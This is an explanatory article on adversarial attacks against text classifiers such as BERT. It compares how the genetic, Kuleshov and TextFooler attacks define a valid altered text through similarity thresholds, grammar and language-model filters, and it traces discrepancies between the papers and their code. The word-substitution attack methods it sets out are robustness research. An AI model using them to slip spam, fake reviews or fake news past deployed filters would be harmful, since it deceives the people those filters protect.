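# Similarity thresholds and grammar checks as definitions of a valid text attack

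## What a valid text attack is, and the automatic tests used to decide it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Modern classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, and they make mistakes. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause such a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in this broad sense, but much of the research uses it more narrowly. In the narrower sense, the attacker starts with an input that the model classifies correctly and changes it a little so that the model gets it wrong.

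The narrower idea comes from work on images. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change a classifier's answer by shifting each number by an amount too small to see. Both versions look the same to a person, so nobody needs to argue about whether the altered one still shows a cat. But Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A reader can see that one word has replaced another, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review. Anyone who attacks a text classifier therefore has to state which changes count as valid.

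### The formal scheme and four kinds of constraint

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game and distinguish five rules for what the attacker may do. The attacker may have to make a change that no human can detect, preserve the content while changing anything else, submit an input that looks real to a person, or submit an input that carries a certain payload, or may be free to submit anything. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter must preserve the content, but can visibly crop the picture because viewers won't mind. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling example. Most attacks on text classifiers follow the second rule, since the attacker receives a text and must preserve what it says. Many also aim to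 produce a text that a reader would take for ordinary and unaltered.

Morris and colleagues turned this into a formal scheme for language. Let F be the classifier, x a text that F classifies correctly, and x' the altered text. A goal function records whether the attacker got the wanted output. In the usual case, any wrong class will do. A set of constraints C₁ to Cₙ, each a yes-or-no function of the two texts, records whether the change was allowed. The attack succeeds when

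F(x') ≠ F(x), and C₁(x, x'), …, Cₙ(x, x') all hold.

A similarity threshold is one such constraint. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the attack TextFooler, defines a valid adversarial example by two conditions: F(x') ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x') ≥ ε. Sim scores how alike two texts are, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. Neither condition involves a human reader, so the claim that x' still means what x meant depends entirely on the choice of constraints and of ε.

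Morris and colleagues sort the constraints in use into four kinds. They illustrate each kind by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a way that violates that constraint.

| Constraint | Altered line that violates it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning changed |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The change introduced a grammatical error |
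| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | A reader may suspect that someone altered the line |

An attack's purpose determines which of these requirements it should satisfy. A student who wants to slip a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Overlap with the original text matters to an attacker who uses misspellings. It is usually measured by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Non-suspicion also depends on context, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

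Most attackers try to preserve a text's meaning because doing so should also preserve its correct label. It usually does, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. When a classifier separates Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes its correct label. An attack can therefore preserve either the meaning or the correct label without preserving the other.

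### Tests of meaning

The most common automatic test of meaning uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, or list of numbers. Text attacks have most often used the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Cer, Yang and colleagues at Google released with the paper *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018). It takes an English string of any length and returns 512 numbers. One version uses a transformer, a neural network that computes a representation of each word based on all the others, and then sums those representations. The other, which needs less computation, averages the vectors of the words and word pairs in the text and passes the average through another neural network. Swapping one word in a two-hundred-word review changes that average only slightly. The team trained both versions on Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums, and added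 a labelled collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

To compare two texts, the attacker encodes both and measures the angle between the vectors u and v. Cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Cer and colleagues themselves preferred another scale, angular similarity:

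sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π.

On the angular scale, a right angle scores 0.5. An angle of 18 degrees gives an angular similarity of 0.90 and a cosine of 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 is stricter on the angular scale. The difference matters most when vectors are nearly parallel, as those of a text and a lightly edited version tend to be. Increasing the angle from 0 to 8 degrees lowers the cosine by about 0.01 and the angular similarity by about 0.04. *MetricBERT* (2022) attributes better training results to this greater sensitivity. The choice of scale doesn't affect a yes-or-no test if the attacker converts the threshold along with the score. Angular distance also obeys the triangle inequality, a property that *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) quotes from the encoder's makers. If an attack swaps words one at a time, the total angular distance from the original therefore cannot exceed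 the sum of the distances covered at each step.

The main evidence for expecting the angle to track meaning was a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity. On its test portion, Cer and colleagues found a correlation with human scores of 0.78 for the transformer version and 0.72 for the averaging version. These correlations are respectable, but they leave plenty of individual pairs on which the encoder and humans disagree. They also come from a fixed set of pairs, whereas an attacker tries many candidates and keeps those that pass. Jin and colleagues carefully call the cosine score an approximation of semantic similarity. The attack in *SSCAE* (2024) still checks its output by USE and cosine.

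A second test of meaning works on single words. Word vectors come from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar company get similar vectors. Unfortunately "east" and "west" keep nearly the same company, as do "expensive" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, proposed a repair. They took existing vectors and lists of 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs, and moved the vectors to minimise a cost with three terms. With distance defined as one minus the cosine, the terms are:

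- a penalty for each antonym pair closer than a distance of 1, which is a right angle;
- a penalty for each synonym pair at any distance above 0;
- a penalty wherever two words that were neighbours in the original space have drifted further apart, so that the information in the old vectors survives.

Before counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one common set of vectors included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people ranked strictly by similarity, the best counter-fitted vectors reached a correlation of 0.74, against 0.69 before and 0.78 for the average human annotator. An attacker who accepts only close neighbours in this space is meant to get synonyms. But the neighbours of "British" after counter-fitting included "London" and "BBC", and among the word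 pairs whose similarity the original vectors had most overrated, "groom" and "bride" stayed badly misranked, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". The method was also built with dialogue systems in mind, where there is no attacker and a program has to recognise "pricey" as another way of asking for an expensive restaurant.

Some papers set the limit on word vectors as a minimum cosine and others as a maximum straight-line distance. Morris and colleagues show that for vectors of length 1, the usual case, these are the same test, because

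‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

A minimum cosine of ε corresponds to a maximum distance of √(2 − 2ε).

### Tests of grammar and fluency

"Afford" is a neighbour of "expensive", but replacing an adjective with a verb makes a sentence ungrammatical. Part-of-speech matching is meant to prevent such swaps. A tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, labels the old word and the candidate, and the attacker discards the candidate if the labels differ. Jin and colleagues say that this step keeps the grammar "mostly maintained", which seems about right, since a tagger with coarse labels marks both "compare" and "compares" as verbs and so accepts the ungrammatical Shakespeare line.

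Stopword rules, which are even cruder, bar the attacker from changing stopwords. These are very common words, many of them grammatical, that standard software libraries keep in lists, such as "the", "when" and "none". Jin and colleagues adopted the rule to avoid breaking the grammar. It also helps preserve meaning, since changing "none" can reverse the sense of a sentence, but it covers only the words on the list.

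Language models offer a more graded test. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully": "blue" or "clear" is a likely continuation and "refrigerator" is not. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of the whole, as in the example from *N-gram Language Models* (2026):

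P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat).

Long texts have tiny probabilities, so researchers correct for length. Perplexity, in the form that *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* sets out, is 2 raised to the negative average log probability per word. For a text of m words this is the same as

PP = P(w₁ … wₘ)^(−1/m).

Suppose a language model gives the three words of "the cat sat" probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/8. Their product is 1/8,000, and the perplexity is the cube root of 8,000, which is 20. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. If "seated" replaces "sat" and has a probability of 1/1,000, the product falls to one in a million and the perplexity rises to 100. An attacker can reject any text whose perplexity passes a limit, or rises too far above that of the original. A related filter keeps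 only the candidates that the model rates most probable at each position. Both filters are meant to select text that reads naturally in context, but neither checks whether the meaning has changed. If "stood" also has a probability of 1/8, "the cat stood" has the same perplexity as "the cat sat".

Masked language models, of which BERT is the best known, are trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Attacks mostly use them to generate candidate replacements, and use the models above to filter candidates. The candidates tend to fit their context well, but they can change the meaning. For example, both "delicious" and "awful" fit in "the food was ___", and a sentiment classifier should treat them differently.

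The last common test is a grammar checker, usually LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. It splits a text into sentences and words, tags each word with its part of speech, and searches for patterns that indicate errors. For example, one sample rule matches the word "bed" followed by "English" and gives "bad English" as the likely correction. Morris and colleagues describe thousands of such hand-written rules for English, plus some statistical checks for rare word sequences and commonly confused words. An attacker runs both texts through the checker and rejects x' if it has more errors than x. According to LanguageTool's *development overview*, the rules describe errors rather than correct sentences. A text that matches no known error pattern can therefore still be ungrammatical.

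Replacing "summer" with "winter" in Shakespeare's line would probably pass the tests of grammar and fluency. Both words are nouns, neither is a stopword, the new sentence is well formed, and there is no obvious reason for a language model to give it a low probability. Only the vector tests could reject the change.

### Sound and complete specifications

Together, the constraints define a set A(x) of allowed texts for each original text x. Let M(x) be the set of all texts that mean the same as x. A specification is sound if A(x) lies inside M(x), so it allows only changes that preserve meaning, and complete if M(x) lies inside A(x), so it allows every such change.

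A rule that lets the attacker replace one noun with any other noun is unsound, because it allows "winter". If a classifier then changes its answer, it may be right, in which case the attack has exposed no error. An incomplete rule leaves some of the classifier's real errors outside the test. Gilmer and colleagues give an example from images, where the standard rule limits the total numerical change in the pixels. A person would barely notice if a whole picture moved sideways by one pixel, but for most images this produces a large numerical change, so the rule forbids it.

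Raising a similarity threshold can only shrink A(x), and it may remove good changes along with bad ones. A threshold can give a sound and complete specification only if every text that preserves the meaning scores higher than every text that doesn't.

### The four parts of an attack

Constraints are one part of an attack, and published results depend on the others too. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that builds every attack from four components:

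- The goal function determines whether the model's output is what the attacker wanted.
- The constraints determine whether an altered text is valid.
- The transformation generates candidates, for instance by swapping a word for its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors or for the suggestions of a masked language model.
- The search method chooses which candidates to try and in what order.

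A simple greedy search removes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's score depends on it, then replaces words, starting with the most important, until the classifier's prediction changes. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines the more successful ones and alters the results. This takes many more queries to the model.

The library reimplements 16 published attacks in this form, and all of them forbid changes to stopwords. The division between components is partly a convention. For example, a limit on how many of a word's nearest neighbours to take is part of the transformation, while a limit on their distance from the word is a constraint, even though both narrow the same list of candidates.

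Separating the search method from the constraints matters because both affect the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an altered text that fools the model and passes the constraints. A better search raises this rate, and so does a lower ε. Jin and colleagues reported a higher rate for TextFooler than an earlier genetic attack had achieved, but they had both changed the search method and loosened the constraints. Morris and colleagues argue that such a comparison cannot show which search is better, and that comparing search methods requires holding the constraints fixed.

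## The genetic attack of 2018: close word vectors and a language-model filter

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) combined two of these tests in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced an early and much-copied attack, usually called the genetic attack after its search method. The attack replaces words with close neighbours among counter-fitted vectors and uses a language model to discard neighbours that fit the sentence badly. The attacker cannot see inside the classifier, but can submit texts and see the predicted class and the classifier's confidence in it. The attacker tries to get the classifier to predict a particular wrong class, called the target, such as "positive" for a negative film review.

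### How the attack replaces words

The basic step, which the paper calls Perturb, changes one word:

1. Perturb picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours within the distance limit. It never picks common articles and prepositions such as "a" and "to".
2. It finds the word's 8 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and drops any at a distance greater than 0.5.
3. A language model from Google, trained on a billion words, scores each remaining neighbour in its context. Perturb keeps the 4 with the highest scores.
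4. Perturb tries these in the sentence and keeps the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the target class.

The third step ranks the candidates but sets no minimum score. If all eight neighbours fit the sentence badly, four still survive, and if the distance limit has left four or fewer, the language model removes none. The fourth step works against the others because it can favour words that change the meaning. If one of the survivors is slightly more positive than the word it replaces, a competent sentiment classifier will move towards "positive", so the attack is likely to choose that word.

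The genetic search first applies Perturb to the original text 60 times to create a population of 60 altered versions. Each version's score is the classifier's confidence in the target class. If the highest-scoring version fools the classifier, the search stops. Otherwise, it keeps that version unchanged and replaces the other 59 with children. To make each child, it randomly draws two parents, favoring those with higher scores, takes each word at random from one of them, and applies Perturb to the result. The search runs for at most 20 generations and may change at most 20% of the words in a film review.

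Mixing parents leaves a small gap in the language-model test, because a word that passed beside one parent's words may end up beside the other parent's words in the child. The paper doesn't describe a second check after mixing, and TextAttack's version of the attack turns that check off.

### Success rates and the human test

Alzantot and colleagues attacked two classifiers. The first, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a text word by word), labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The second was 83% accurate at textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The attack on the second classifier could change up to 25% of the words in the hypothesis and none in the premise. It tried to change the classifier's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse.

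| Task | Correctly classified texts attacked | Attack success rate | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, genetic search | 1,000 | 97% | 14.7% |
| Sentiment, Perturb applied greedily | 1,000 | 52% | 19% |
| Entailment, genetic search | 500 | 70% | 23% |

The two sentiment rows use the same rules for replacing words but different search methods, so the gain from 52% to 97% is due to the search. Morris and colleagues later found that the genetic search also beats TextFooler's search under equal constraints. The rate on entailment is probably lower because the texts are shorter. The average hypothesis has nine words, so the cap allows about two changes, while the reviews have up to 100 words.

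One of the paper's examples is a review containing "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying" and changed two other words. The classifier's prediction changed from "negative" with 78% confidence to "positive" with about 60%. No reader would take the new version for praise, so this is a real error by the classifier. However, the language model allowed "the one part I considered slightly funny" to become "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which is ungrammatical without "as" after "regarded".

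Twenty volunteers then judged the altered reviews in two ways. They first labelled 100 of them as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. This tests whether the alterations preserved the label, but the volunteers did not label the unaltered reviews, so the other 7.7% of answers could reflect either ordinary disagreement or a change in sentiment.

In the second part, the volunteers rated the similarity of 100 pairs, each with an original and its altered version, from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues took to show that the perceived difference was small. That seems generous, since the middle of the scale is 2.5. Similarity is also the wrong measure for a claim about meaning, because two reviews that differ in a single word are similar in an obvious sense even if that word reverses the verdict.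 When Morris and colleagues later asked other people whether the attack's changes preserved meaning, the average answer was 2.70 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement.

The volunteers did not judge any entailment examples, although small shifts in meaning matter more there. In the paper's example, the premise describes a runner striving for the finish line, and the attack changes the hypothesis from "A runner wants to head for the finish line" to "A racer wants to head for the finish line". Someone can run for a finish line without being in a race, so a strict reader might no longer call this entailment, but the classifier's new answer, "contradiction", is still wrong.

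### The Kuleshov attack and its two limits

Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, had developed a similar attack at about the same time. They set one numerical limit on the change in meaning and another on the change in language-model probability. An altered text x' had to satisfy both

‖v − v'‖ < 0.2 and |log P(x') − log P(x)| < 2.

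Here v and v' are the averages of the counter-fitted word vectors in each text, and P is a language model's probability for the whole text. The logarithm is natural, so its unit is the nat, and 2 nats correspond to a factor of about 7.4. The attack tried each word's 15 nearest neighbours, made the single replacement that helped most, and repeated this until it succeeded or had replaced half the words.

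Kuleshov and colleagues chose these settings by hand, looking for "a reasonable tradeoff between the strength and the coherence" of the results. They did not calibrate either number against human judgments of meaning. For spam they dropped the language-model limit, because the messages were often so malformed that the model was no longer useful.

The limit on meaning is much weaker than it looks, because replacing one word in a text of n words moves the average by only the distance between the old and new vectors divided by n. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so in a text of more than ten words, any single replacement moves the average by less than the limit of 0.2. Counter-fitting tries to put antonyms at least at a right angle, which is a distance of about 1.41. At exactly that distance, swapping a word for its antonym passes in any text of eight words or more, and 14 such swaps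 pass in a text of 100 words. In practice, then, preserving meaning depended mostly on the list of 15 neighbours, which had no distance limit of its own.

Some of the paper's examples passed these checks even though the meaning changed. In a review of a Thai restaurant, "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest thai food", and "chewy" meat became "succulent". In a spam message, "dear homeowner" became "pricey landowner", because "dear" can also mean expensive. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge such errors. They list news stories in which "Monday" became "Thursday" and "republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama", and suggest that a program for recognising names could prevent some of them. They also suggest that factual errors may not matter to someone who writes fake reviews or fake news. That is reasonable if the attacker only needs the text to keep its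 label, but it means abandoning the claim that the meaning stays the same.

On restaurant reviews from Yelp, the attack cut an LSTM's accuracy from 95.3% to 24.0%, while random replacements under the same rules left it at 94.5%. Five human raters per text labelled 93% of the original reviews correctly and 87% of the altered ones. This six-point gap could be chance, since each task had only 100 texts, and on spam the raters did better on the altered texts (93%) than on the originals (87%). Unlike Alzantot and colleagues, this team tested raters on the original texts. But it asked them only to label each text and rate its writing quality, not to judge whether the two versions meant the same thing.

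### What a language-model limit can detect

A language-model filter is a reasonable test for wrong word forms and for synonyms that don't fit the context, both of which are common when an attack chooses replacements using word vectors. But it doesn't check meaning, so it can reject a good synonym and accept an antonym.

In the example below, only the last word of the sentence "Overall, the acting was good" changes, so the change in the sentence's log-probability equals the change in that word's log-probability. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

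| Last word | Illustrative probability | Change from "good", in nats | Within 2 nats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.04 | 0 | |
| bad | 0.03 | −0.3 | Yes |
| commendable | 0.002 | −3.0 | No |
| goods | 0.000002 | −9.9 | No |

The limit correctly rejects "goods", which is ungrammatical. But it also rejects "commendable", which keeps the verdict favourable, and accepts "bad", which reverses it. Loosening the limit to 5 nats would admit "commendable", but any limit that admits "commendable" also admits "bad". Ranking the candidates, as the genetic attack does, would put "bad" first among the three replacements. Both attacks therefore depend on the word vectors to keep "bad" off the list.

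Kuleshov and colleagues had another reason to limit the change in both directions. They wanted a badly written original to stay about as badly written, and they trained their language model on the same texts as the classifier so that it would learn what a typical review or news story looks like. This trigram model predicted each word from the two before it, so it missed anything that depended on a longer stretch of text. It failed to stop "isis petition responsibility for shooting", where "petition" replaced "claim", and "never until has an fbi director", where "until" replaced "before".

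The limit also applies to the text as a whole, so it is strict on the total but loose on single words. In a text of 100 words, a change of 2 nats alters the perplexity by only about 2%. But if one replacement raises the log-probability by 1.5, another can lower it by 3 and the total will be only 1.5 below the original. An awkward word can therefore pass because the attack has made another part of the text more predictable.

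The effect of such a limit depends on the language model used. TextAttack's version of the Kuleshov attack keeps the limit of 2 but replaces the trigram model with GPT-2, a far larger neural model that uses much more context, so a word substitution that passes with one model can fail with the other. This version also forbids changes to stopwords, although the original attack changed "with" to "among" in one of the paper's examples.

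### One threshold, several readings

The genetic attack's distance limit of 0.5 has a similar problem, because it can be read in three ways. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is one minus half the squared Euclidean distance. If 0.5 is the Euclidean distance, the lowest cosine allowed is 0.875. If it is the squared distance, the lowest is 0.75. If it is the cosine distance, usually defined as one minus the cosine, the lowest is 0.5.

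| What the limit of 0.5 applies to | Lowest cosine accepted | Widest angle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.875 | 29° |
| Squared distance | 0.75 | 41° |
| Cosine distance | 0.5 | 60° |

A neighbour with a cosine of 0.8 to the original word fails on the first reading and passes on the other two.

The paper describes its limit as a Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.875. A comment in TextAttack's code for the attack also describes the limit as a Euclidean distance of 0.5. But TextAttack's distance function adds up the squared differences without taking the square root, so the minimum cosine similarity it enforces is 0.75. The documentation calls the result "MSE (L2) distance". Neither term is correct, because a mean squared error would divide the sum by the number of dimensions and an L2 distance would take its square root.

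Morris and colleagues also give 0.75 as the genetic attack's threshold. This matches TextAttack's code, but it is weak independent evidence because Morris and Lifland worked on both. The 2018 paper doesn't say how its program computed the distance, so we can't tell from its wording alone which limit produced the 97%. Another library, OpenAttack, uses a default limit of 0.5 on counter-fitted vectors and lets the user choose between Euclidean and cosine distance. At that limit, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance reduces the lowest accepted cosine similarity from 0.875 to 0.5.

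There is a similar confusion about the Kuleshov attack's limit on meaning. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists it as a cosine similarity, but the code applies a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.2. The conversion formula doesn't apply here because it requires vectors of length 1, and the average of several such vectors is usually shorter.

Even a correctly converted limit applies to only one replacement at a time. As the paper describes it, Perturb measures the distance from the word currently in the text, which may itself be a replacement. Two steps of cosine 0.75 in the same direction make an angle of about 83 degrees, leaving the final word with a cosine of only 0.125 to the original. TextAttack's version prevents this by forbidding a second change to the same word. The limit also matters beyond this attack, because Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) later used sets of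 counter-fitted neighbours in proofs of robustness, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

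## TextFooler: a sentence-similarity threshold, part-of-speech matching and a stopword list

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, takes its candidate words from the same counter-fitted vectors as the genetic attack but has no language-model filter. It adds part-of-speech matching, a ban on changing stopwords, and a similarity test on the whole sentence using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). The released program applied several of these tests differently from the paper's description, which affects how much a text can differ from its original.

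### How the attack picks its replacements

The attacker again sees only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores. To rank the words by importance, the attacker deletes each word wᵢ in turn from the text X, submits what is left (X∖wᵢ), and measures the drop in confidence in the correct class Y:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

If the deletion makes the classifier switch to another class, the attacker adds the rise in confidence in that class to the score. A deletion that lowers confidence in the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 without a switch scores 0.3. A deletion that causes a switch by lowering that confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 and raising confidence in the other class from 0.1 to 0.7 scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

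After dropping the stopwords, the attacker goes through the remaining words once, starting with the most important. Each word gets the same treatment:

1. Find up to 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, with a cosine above 0.7 to the old word.
2. Discard those with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and keep it only if the USE similarity exceeds the threshold ε.
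4. If any of the survivors changes the classifier's prediction, choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
5. Otherwise, choose the one that most reduces confidence in the correct class, and go on to the next word.

TextFooler therefore uses similarity to choose between candidates only at the last replacement. Before that, it picks a candidate that barely passes the threshold over a near-perfect synonym if that candidate lowers the classifier's confidence more. The genetic attack had the same bias, but it chose among at most 8 neighbours rather than 50.

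Jin and colleagues say they set the values 50 and 0.7 "empirically", to balance variety against similarity. They give no value for ε, although their definition of a valid adversarial example depends on it.

### Reported success rates

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The table gives the results against BERT, their strongest classifier. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

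| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Average USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| AG (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
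| Fake (real or fake news) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 0.76 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 96% | 18.5% | 0.45 |
| MultiNLI (entailment, matched set) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 89% | 15.2% | 0.57 |

Much of the drop in accuracy comes from TextFooler's ranking of words. When Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order, with the same tests and the same share of words changed, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack, and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%.

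They also compared TextFooler with older attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, it succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the genetic attack. On SNLI, the rates were 95.8% and 70.0%. On Yelp, TextFooler reached 97.8% and the Kuleshov attack 74.8%. The paper describes the target models as the same, but the genetic attack's figures exactly match those Alzantot and colleagues published, and the 74.8% can be calculated from the accuracies Kuleshov and colleagues reported. The older attacks were therefore probably tested on their own teams' classifiers, which weakens the comparison, as do the differences in constraints.

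The reported average similarities are also poor evidence that the attack preserved meaning. Jin and colleagues ran a regression and found that the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in average similarity for classification and 97% for entailment. They took this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It also suggests that the average USE score adds little to a count of replaced words, which can't distinguish a good synonym from a bad one. The regression seems to use averages over whole datasets, so USE may still distinguish better between individual texts.

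### The human evaluation in the paper

Jin and colleagues had human judges assess 100 altered texts from MR, made to fool an LSTM, and 100 from SNLI, made to fool BERT. Two judges completed each task independently. All were native English speakers with a university-level education, and they had to pass a trial batch first.

| Question | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
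| Grammar of the altered texts, from 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Original and altered text received the same label | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity (similar = 1, ambiguous = 0.5, dissimilar = 0) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The judges assessed grammar and labels on a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, with no obvious cue to which were altered. That is a better design than the genetic attack's label test. The judges also rated similarity directly, but a score of 0.91 could mean that 91 texts in 100 were similar and 9 dissimilar, or that 82 were similar and 18 ambiguous, which are quite different results for an attack meant to preserve meaning.

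The 85% agreement on SNLI means that people gave the altered text a different label from the original in 15% of pairs, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Some of this must be ordinary disagreement, since entailment is hard even for people. But if every such case were a real change of label, the attack's success rate against BERT on SNLI would fall from 96% to about 81%, because those cases would no longer clearly count as classifier errors. Judges whom Morris and colleagues recruited in 2020 rated TextFooler's changes less favourably.

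Jin and colleagues list three kinds of error in their own attack. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", it replaced "shows" with "testify", a synonym of the wrong sense. It also changed "is biking" to "is motorcycle", which is ungrammatical. Finally, they warn that replacing "kid" with "girl" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, since a kid in a red hat need not be a girl. Such a swap reads well and would usually be harmless in a film review.

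### A threshold of 0.5 and a missing division by pi

Most of what is publicly known about how TextFooler's released code differs from its paper comes from TextAttack, whose developers rebuilt the attack and explained their settings in comments. The first difference is the minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement. The paper gives 0.7, but the developers write that the released code and "some empirical results" point to 0.5. This raises the maximum angle between the vectors from about 46 degrees to 60, so TextFooler's candidates could lie considerably further from the original word than the paper allowed, or than the 41 degrees allowed in TextAttack's genetic attack.

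The second difference concerns ε. According to the same comments, the code used a sentence threshold of 0.5 on what was meant to be angular similarity, but left out the division by π. With θ as the angle between two sentence vectors in radians, the intended score and the score in the code were

intended: 1 − θ/π  in the code: 1 − θ.

The first always lies between 0 and 1, as the paper requires of its similarity function. The second drops below zero once the angle exceeds 1 radian, or 57 degrees. To find out what the code accepted, set its score to at least 0.5:

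1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians.

One radian is 180/π degrees, so the limit is 0.5 × 57.3 = 28.6 degrees. On the two standard scales this gives

angular similarity = 1 − 0.5/π = 1 − 0.159 = 0.841,

cosine similarity = cos(0.5) = 0.878.

TextAttack divides by π correctly and sets its threshold to 0.840845057, which accepts the same angles as the original code. Someone who took the number 0.5 at face value would build a very different test:

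| What a threshold of 0.5 applies to | Widest angle accepted | Lowest cosine accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − θ, as in the code | 28.6° | 0.878 |
| Cosine similarity | 60° | 0.5 |
| Angular similarity, 1 − θ/π | 90° | 0 |

The mistake made the attack stricter. With the division in place, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted sentence vectors at right angles to each other, which is hardly a restriction. The mistake also means that the 0.5 threshold can't be reused in a program that lacks the faulty formula. The paper describes the score as a cosine, which adds to the difficulty. The later attack BAE inherited this way of scoring sentences.

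Users of the original program had little reason to notice any of this. *TextFooler*, the guide to the released code by Jin, Jin and colleagues, explains six arguments for running the attack, such as the path to the data and the name of the target model, but none sets a similarity threshold or the amount of text to compare. Other versions of the attack use different settings. AI-Testing, an open-source testing toolkit, lists defaults for TextFooler of 30 candidates, a minimum word cosine of 0.5 and a USE threshold of 0.8. That threshold accepts angles of up to 36 degrees if it is an angular similarity, or 37 if it is a cosine, compared with 28.6 in the code that TextAttack describes. A success rate for "TextFooler" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which program produced it.

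### A 15-word window, and no sentence test for short texts

TextAttack's version encodes a window of 15 words, normally the replaced word and seven words on each side, and compares that passage before and after the replacement. This makes the test stricter for long texts such as IMDB reviews, where almost any single replacement would pass if the encoder read the whole text.

However, the test can miss contradictions between distant sentences. Suppose a reviewer praises a restaurant in the first sentence and refers back to that praise in the tenth. A replacement in the first sentence can make the two contradict each other, but the tenth lies outside the window. The test also doesn't limit the total change. In a long review, the attack can make one replacement in each of a dozen separate passages, and every passage can pass on its own.

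Under TextAttack's settings for TextFooler, a text shorter than the 15-word window skips the sentence test and passes automatically. Both the window and this exemption are off by default, and the developers turned them on specifically for this attack. The exemption matters a great deal for the datasets that Jin and colleagues used, because the average hypothesis has 8 words in SNLI and 11 in MultiNLI. Sentences in MR average 20 words, so a fair number of those must fall below 15 as well.

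One of the paper's showcase examples is right at the length cutoff for the similarity test. In "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The sentence has 12 words, so it would skip the test unless the program also counts the three punctuation marks, which bring it to exactly 15. The new version is still a complaint, so the classifier was wrong to change its answer, but it's unclear whether the sentence encoder helped preserve the meaning.

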